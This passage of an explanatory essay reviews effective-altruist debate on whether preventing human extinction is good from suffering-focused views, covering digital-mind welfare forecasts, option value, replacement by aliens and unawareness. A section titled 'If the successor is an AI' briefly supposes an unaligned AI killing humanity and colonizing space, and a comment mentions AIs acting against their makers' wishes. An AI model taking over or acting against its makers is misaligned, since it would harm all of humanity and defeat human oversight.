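He also doubts that future agents will be so benevolent, because the values that come to dominate will be the ones that spread best, whether or not they are good for anyone's welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had anticipated this worry with an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Altruists who plan far ahead will gather power too, since they need it to do good later, so competition should favour patience over selfishness. DiGiovanni replies that a paperclip maximizer is also patient, and that a superintelligent sadist or a dictator with an indefinitely long life might be too. He grants that people today who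 care about the distant future tend to be altruists, and that if a single power took lasting control, competition would stop mattering and the outcome would depend on that power's character.

DiGiovanni expects the strong to mistreat the weak even for a mild convenience, as they have done with farmed animals and oppressed humans. He doubts that reflection would correct this. Any civilization that lasts will descend from beings who wanted to exist and multiply, so even after reflection it may favour more life, even if that means more suffering. This argument is hard to reconcile with his acceptance of reflected preferences as the moral standard. If a civilization would endorse a populous future with some agony in it after careful reflection, then that future is good by his standard. To avoid this conclusion, he has to hold that the pressure to survive would distort the reflection itself, which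 is possible but hard to check.

Forecasts about the welfare of digital minds are slightly optimistic on balance. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists. One question asked whether the combined welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one exists. The 52 who answered gave a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), and 20% expected a negative balance. The optimists thought that developers might design minds to be happy, perhaps because happy ones work better, and that digital minds might be able to edit their own bad states. The pessimists expected users to treat digital minds as tools or entertainment, and some feared that training by reward and punishment would hurt them.

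Other answers in the survey cast doubt on the idea that minds built for bliss will dominate. Respondents were asked what share of digital minds humans would have created on purpose, and one large group said almost none while another said almost all. If most digital minds come about by accident, few will have been designed to be happy. The median respondent also expected minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare to make up only 7.5% of the total after ten years. But ten years is very short compared with the billions of years that matter here, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds especially likely or important.

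### Could descendants change their minds?

If we are unsure whether settling space would be good, we might keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants decide. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate it with made-up values for space colonization, giving each of these four cases a probability of 25%:

| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
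|---|---|---|
| A suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
| A balanced view is right | −5 | +100 |

The average is −3.75. If good agents can discover that the suffering-focused view is right and stay at home, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. The −100 does not change, because indifferent agents would not use the option. In a fuller model, where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth 0.07.

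*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis in philosophy, explains why the figure should be small. Humanity's descendants could stop a bad future only if they were able and willing. Beings that powerful, coordinated and altruistic would rarely end up in a bad future, and if they did, they could usually improve it without dying out. A small group might also misuse the option by ending a civilization that was going very well.

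DiGiovanni agrees, and adds that people who changed their minds after colonization began might be unable to stop suffering from spreading. The option is worth more to someone whose doubts are mainly about ethics, because good descendants could resolve those doubts, but it is worth nothing to someone who mainly fears that descendants will not be altruistic.

### Do good futures need more to go right?

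To support his argument that value is complex while pain is bad enough by itself, DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka's comparison of two imaginary worlds. Hurka says that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure may be better than nothing but is surely not very good, while a world containing only intense physical pain is terrible. DiGiovanni admits that the word "mindless" tilts the comparison a little, but he thinks many people would share Hurka's reaction.

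Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, described a similar feeling in an online debate among several writers, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). John expected suffering to make up a very small part of what our descendants do with their energy, but found the thought of maximal pleasure underwhelming and that of maximal suffering awful. John worried that these extremes might determine the total.

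Suppose an excellent future needs ten independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met. The chance of meeting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If every other future has a value of −1, the expected value is positive only if excellent futures have an average value above about 8.3.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say in a footnote that their optimism does not require most futures to be good, because they expect the bad ones to be much closer to zero in value than the good ones. Agents in a good future would spend vast resources on making things as valuable as possible, while agents in a bad one would mostly pursue goals that mean nothing to us and spend very little on making things terrible. DiGiovanni replies that if value is complex, the same resources produce less of it, even in good futures. Many people who think value is complex would refuse to enter a machine that gave them perfect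 experiences, so they can't count simulated bliss as a great success, even if it takes few resources to produce.

DiGiovanni accepts several limits on the argument in his footnotes. It is weaker for anyone who thinks simple pleasure cancels simple pain, even if they also think simple pleasure falls far short of the ideal. It is also weaker for hedonists, who think happiness is the only good. He offers them a different argument, that since they already believe most people are mistaken in valuing knowledge or beauty for its own sake, they should consider whether people make the same mistake about happiness. He also says that uncertainty about how hard it is to create value should make everyone's estimates less extreme in both directions, and that if creating value is hard, other efforts to improve the future will also achieve less.

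Recent work supports the idea that the best futures are a narrow target. In *Better Futures*, a series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe such as extinction, but he expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of that best value (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

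MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the low figure with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more. A single flaw can remove most of the value of an otherwise very good civilization. They give the example of a society that treats digital beings as property, which might leave those beings far worse off than they could have been, even if they did not suffer.

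However, the model can't show that survival is bad, because none of its factors are ever negative. A low score means a lost opportunity. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be vastly better than the present world.

DiGiovanni's argument gets more support from MacAskill and Moorhouse's findings about views that cap the value of good things but not the disvalue of bad ones. Suppose a happy civilization around one star already reaches half the cap, and a miserable civilization of the same size is as bad as the happy one is good. A civilization spread over 10²² stars then loses half its possible value if it uses one star's worth of resources to produce misery. If each further star's worth of misery is equally bad, two stars' worth cancel all the good, and three make the civilization worse than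 extinction. Baker's example of isolated planets, in which each planet is good but the universe as a whole is bad, raises the same problem.

### Relieving suffering elsewhere

Survival could still reduce suffering overall if the universe already contains a great deal of it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the effect from a suffering-focused standpoint, on which creating new happiness counts for nothing. They look only at the resources that future agents devote to altruistic or anti-altruistic ends, and assume the following:

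- There is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things we would care about on reflection.
- If it is, agents will spend 25% of their altruistic resources on relieving what is bad there.
- A unit of resources relieves as much suffering as it could create.
- Agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic ends as on anti-altruistic ones.

The estimate assumes a harmful share of 1/40, or 2.5%. The expected relief is 20% × 25% × 97.5%, or about 5%, so a surviving humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it caused.

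DiGiovanni accepts everything except the ratio. He agrees that an advanced civilization could help extraterrestrials cheaply, or even by accident, as cities have probably reduced the number of suffering wild animals. But agents who love life may think they are helping when they multiply it, and so create more extreme suffering. He would allow a ratio of 10 to 1 at most, and this reverses the result:

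| Altruistic to anti-altruistic effort | Suffering caused | Suffering relieved |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 21 to 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 10% | 4.5% |

Relief and harm are equal at a ratio of 21 to 1, and no evidence shows whether the future ratio will be higher or lower. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that every input is a guess, and other inputs matter too. If the chance that the universe already contains suffering is 10% instead of 20%, relief at 40 to 1 falls to 2.4%, slightly less than the harm. They also call their result an upper bound, because there may not be enough suffering within reach to use up a quarter of all altruistic effort.

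The dispute about the ratio matters less to people who also value new happiness. At a ratio of 10 to 1, agents spend 85.5% of these resources on new happiness and cause 5.5 percentage points more suffering than they relieve. If creating happiness is as efficient as relieving suffering, the balance stays positive unless suffering counts more than about 15.5 times as much as happiness. MacAskill thinks it should count roughly four to ten times as much.

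These figures exclude the suffering that agents cause as a by-product of pursuing their own ends, such as the suffering of digital workers, though both sides consider it a serious danger. If agents spent ten times as much on those ends as on altruistic and anti-altruistic ones combined, and this spending caused suffering at only 0.25% of the rate of deliberate cruelty, it would add another 2.5% to the harm. That would be enough to cancel the benefit that Brauner and Grosse-Holz found at 40 to 1.

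## What follows for preventing extinction, from AI or other causes?

Even if human space colonization would do more harm than good, preventing human extinction isn't necessarily harmful if somebody else would colonize the same space in humanity's absence and do more harm.

### When others take humanity's place

DiGiovanni turns this into a test. Give human colonization a value of −1. Let *p* be the chance that nonhumans colonize space if humanity dies out, and let *x* be how many times worse their colonization would be. Extinction then has an expected value of −*px*, so saving humanity is better only if *px* is greater than 1, or

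*x* > 1/*p*

He reports that Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed 30% for *p*, so the nonhumans would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as humans. If they were only twice as bad, extinction would have a value of −0.6, which is still better than −1.

Latecomers would also get less space. A new technological species on Earth would probably need millions of years to evolve, and aliens might need billions. If they could reach only half the region that humans could have settled, *x* would have to exceed 6.7.

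Whether *x* could be that large depends partly on how bad one thinks humans would be. In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that nonhumans would achieve a worse ratio of good to bad than humans, and would create no more of the two combined. If the combined amount is the same, their formula gives these values:

| Good per unit of bad in a human future | *x* if nonhumans achieve half that ratio | *x* if nonhumans create nothing good |
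|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 30%, only a mild pessimist can pass the test, because if human colonization is slightly bad on balance, a successor can easily be several times worse. Someone who gives happiness no weight is in the bottom row, where nonhumans can't be worse than humans.

Commenting on the critique, Jim Buhler gave a reason to doubt the assumption about the combined amount. He argued that civilizations that want to spread life regardless of its quality should settle more space than compassionate ones, which would sometimes hold back, so the aliens who fill the universe may mostly be the indifferent kind. DiGiovanni found this reasonable, but suggested that evolution might not produce beings with such a single-minded aim, or that a single power with other goals might take control of their civilization.

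Michael St. Jules warned that if humanity's descendants met such aliens, the aliens might threaten them with torture on an astronomical scale to make them give up territory, or fight a long war over it. If survival added 0.2 to the harm through such encounters, the bar at 30% would rise from 3.3 to 4. Buhler agreed, and added that indifferent aliens might be preferable to compassionate humans, whose AIs could end up in conflicts and do the opposite of what their makers wanted.

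Humans are the only known technological species, and DiGiovanni doesn't think anyone can say with confidence whether aliens would be better or worse. He credits humans with extending moral concern from their own tribe to other peoples and, in part, to animals. But he also points to factory farming, genocide and a tendency to plan attacks that is unusual among primates.

A 2025 series of EA Forum posts on alien civilizations gives a much lower threshold for *x*. Using Tristan Cook's 2022 model of how common spacefaring civilizations are, it estimates that other civilizations would eventually take 84% or more of humanity's potential resources. This figure includes both the chance that others come and the share they reach, so *x* needs to exceed only about 1.2. Lukas Finnveden's more conservative 2019 model gives 64%, which raises the threshold to about 1.6.

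Both percentages depend on the contested view that a person's choice also settles what their exact copies choose. A vast universe may contain such copies. Universes with more civilizations tend to contain more of them, so they get more weight, at least until they are so crowded that we should have seen another civilization. On causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, the share is at most 50% with Cook's model and at most 1% with Finnveden's. The bar is then at least 2 or at least 100, respectively.

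The same series includes a guess that other civilizations would create 95% to 99% as much value as humans would from the same resources. If they are that similar, *x* is close to 1, and a pessimist narrowly fails the test even at 84%. But extinction would then matter much less, to optimists as well as pessimists, because it would change the total value by only about 16% of what humanity would have contributed. Using a slightly more cautious figure for similarity, the series concludes that preventing extinction from nuclear war or pandemics is worth about three quarters less than longtermists would otherwise think.

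### If the successor is an AI

An unaligned AI that killed humanity would probably colonize space itself, and it could start almost at once. This means that *p* is close to 1 and that the territory latecomers lose by starting later hardly matters, so preventing the takeover is good for a pessimist if *x* is greater than 1.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect nearly all moral views to favour colonization inspired by human values over colonization by an AI with arbitrary ones. Such an AI might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools, without caring about their welfare. DiGiovanni, following Tomasik, thinks it plausible that the AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans, though he calls this very tentative. He reasons that agents with aims unrelated to ours are likely to create less of both what we value and what we oppose. He adds that the difference may be small, since suffering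 is easy to produce unintentionally.

Even on their most sceptical view, Brauner and Grosse-Holz make an exception for AI. This disagreement affects that exception, because an AI's colonization of space shows only that *p* is high. If *x* is 1.1, preventing the takeover gains 0.1, and if *x* is 0.9, it loses 0.1. Either effect is small compared with that of an asteroid that leaves space empty. For an optimist who values a human future at +1 and an AI's future at 0, preventing the same takeover gains 1.

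Some AI safety work can also make the future better without changing who controls it. DiGiovanni distinguishes alignment research aimed at preventing extinction from research that would improve future lives if they exist. A pessimist can support the second kind whatever the value of *x*.

### Side effects and practical advice

Work against extinction might still be worth doing because it also helps avert lesser catastrophes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of averting those is half as large as the benefit of averting extinction. They think society is on an unusually promising course by historical standards. Since nobody understands why, it might not return to that course after a collapse. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is less worried about a collapse. He would hate to see civilization destroyed, but he expects a rebuilt one to recover most of its potential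 for altruism as long as people keep reflecting on their values.

Side effects of that size could change a pessimist's verdict when combined with the chance of replacement. If *px* is 0.6, saving humanity has a value of −0.4, which side effects worth 0.5 would outweigh. But the 0.5 is an optimist's estimate, and a pessimist may value the side effects less. DiGiovanni points out that lesser catastrophes also make space colonization slightly less likely, which a pessimist has to count as a benefit of those catastrophes.

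DiGiovanni mainly replies that people who want these benefits can pursue them directly. Longtermists often choose which risks to work on by how likely they are to kill everyone, so their priorities will differ from those of someone who wants to prevent lesser catastrophes. AI is the clearest case, since Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that work on AI risk doesn't have this side effect. They also accept that narrowly targeted work probably promotes peace and coordination less than broad efforts do. Work on s-risks often requires coordination too, so promoting it doesn't give extinction work an obvious advantage. DiGiovanni does see promise in preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation.

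He firmly opposes trying to make extinction more likely, even for people whose moral view implies that extinction would be good in principle. Disruptive or violent acts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, would violate the cooperation that altruists owe to people with other values, and could bring about catastrophes short of extinction. Moral uncertainty and common sense also count against such acts. People with many different values can support the alternatives he prefers, such as building safeguards against s-risks into AI systems, which would need some coordination between AI developers and governments.

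Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue on practical grounds that preventing extinction should remain a high priority. People already know of specific risks this century and have reasonable ideas for reducing them, and success would matter for millions of years. It seems easier to prevent one event than to improve today's values in a way that lasts that long. They admit that changing values could be just as urgent if humanity is about to make its values permanent.

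### How other effective altruists responded

In 2022, five people published a case against Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion as part of a red-teaming challenge, an exercise in finding flaws in a widely held claim. They had committed to that side before doing much of the research, and several were new to the subject. At the end, they gave their own probabilities that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. Three gave 85%, 55% (assuming classical utilitarianism) and 50%. A fourth gave 95% for preventing extinction by AI and 75% for preventing extinction from other causes.

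The fifth author gave only a 30% chance that it would be good to press a button that lowered the risk of extinction and changed nothing else, but a 75% chance that actual work against extinction does good overall. Treating these as independent, this author calculated a 52.5% chance (0.7 × 0.75) that pressing the button is bad and the actual work is good. On that view, preventing a supervolcano eruption might be a poor use of resources because it resembles pressing the button, while work on AI and pandemics also prevents other harms. The team had been arguing the negative side, but none of them thought that actual work against extinction was more likely to be bad than good.

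In March 2025 the EA Forum held a debate week on whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. The organizers defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, including AIs. Under this definition, an AI could kill every human and build its own civilization without causing extinction. MacAskill warned that the definition would confuse people, since it counted most AI safety work as improving the future rather than preventing extinction.

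The organizers also counted reducing the risk of futures worse than nothing as improving the future. A reader could therefore agree with DiGiovanni about priorities without deciding whether survival is good. Some participants favoured preventing extinction because more moral views support it or because its effects are more likely to last. Others expected great suffering in the future and preferred to work on reducing it.

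The forum user jackva objected to holding the debate at all, arguing that few projects predictably prevent extinction or improve the future without doing both, so settling the question would change little. Jackva also argued that publicly discussing trade-offs between extinction and other losses could alienate people whose support the movement needs. The first argument is strongest for AI, where the same work might prevent both extinction and terrible futures. It is weaker for asteroid defence, which does little except keep people alive.

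### Can anyone tell whether such work does good?

One participant in the debate week admitted having no idea which side was right, and another called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view. DiGiovanni defended a similar conclusion the same year in a sequence of posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. He argues that people who give weight to all the consequences of their acts, however distant, are not justified in thinking any strategy better than another, or than doing nothing.

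DiGiovanni uses "unawareness" to mean that, besides not knowing which future will occur, we picture most possible futures only vaguely and have never thought of others. The description "a misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers both spiteful AIs and harmless ones. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might try to speed up the development of superintelligence to prevent other catastrophes.

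DiGiovanni thinks that many values are equally reasonable for possibilities this vague, so picking one is arbitrary and the expected value should be a range. To illustrate with the replacement test, suppose someone can only narrow *x* to between 0.5 and 3, and the share of space that others would take to between 10% and 84%. The value of saving humanity, compared with letting it die out, then ranges from −0.95 to +1.52.

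A conventional longtermist would weight these possibilities and report an average. DiGiovanni concludes that if the evidence gives no reason to prefer one set of weights, neither outcome is better and they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, any small benefit to one would make it better. Here, adding 0.01 in favour of survival only moves the range to between −0.94 and +1.53, which still includes zero.

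He also rejects the hope that unknown effects cancel out. Each time people discover an important new consideration, they learn that the effects they had been ignoring did not cancel. And they can't assume that the possibilities they have thought of are typical of the rest, because they may be more likely to notice the ones that interest them.

The argument also undermines DiGiovanni's advice from 2021, because we would have to compare the effects of reducing s-risks with those of other strategies. When a reader asked how promoting wisdom, cooperation and knowledge could backfire, he replied that they might empower people whose aims conflict with one's own, and mentioned that technological progress had made factory farming worse. The reader suggested that cooperation could help make a bad regime permanent, a danger that also applies to the coordination DiGiovanni once recommended for preventing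 s-risks. He thinks that concern for the impartial good gives people no more reason to do such work than to look after their loved ones, though he doesn't conclude that the work is harmful. He thinks people may need guidance from other ethical perspectives.

Hilary Greaves and MacAskill anticipated part of this argument in 2021. They thought that failing to consider a detail is much like lacking any other information. It may lead to a different estimate and a worse decision, but people can still act on the estimate they have. DiGiovanni answers that someone who is merely uncertain knows what each possible outcome would be worth, while someone who hasn't imagined an outcome must guess its value. This answer is convincing only if the guesses contain too little information to favour one option, which is the point in dispute.

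In the comments, Vasco Grilo argued that a guess even slightly better than chance is informative. People can give each face of a die a probability of one in six without picturing the astronomical number of precise positions in which it can land. DiGiovanni replied that only the upper face matters in a game of dice, whereas an impartial altruist cares about the welfare of every being in every future.

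Grilo also argued that two worlds differing only in the position of one electron must be comparable. Since a long chain of such tiny changes connects any two worlds, he inferred that all worlds are comparable. DiGiovanni pointed out that a tiny change can push the end of a range across zero, just as it can turn a precise estimate from slightly positive to slightly negative. Even if each world is comparable with its neighbour, the worlds at the two ends of the chain may not be comparable with each other.

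Grilo's own example was donating to a charity that helps farmed shrimps, which he called robustly beneficial in expectation. Some months later, he wrote that he had been a bit overconfident and no longer knew whether stunning shrimps with electricity, the charity's main achievement, raised or lowered total welfare, because it might affect vast numbers of tiny animals in the soil. He concluded that research on soil animals should come first, so he still thought some options were better than others.

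Another commenter questioned whether impartial altruism must account for everything that will ever happen. Someone who divides aid equally among all the people they can reach is also impartial and doesn't need a forecast of the next billion years. DiGiovanni replied that effective altruists rarely justify their work this way, and that giving less weight to later generations seems arbitrary. His reply has force against longtermists, whose case rests on the far future, but much less against someone who wants to stop a pandemic because it would kill people alive now.
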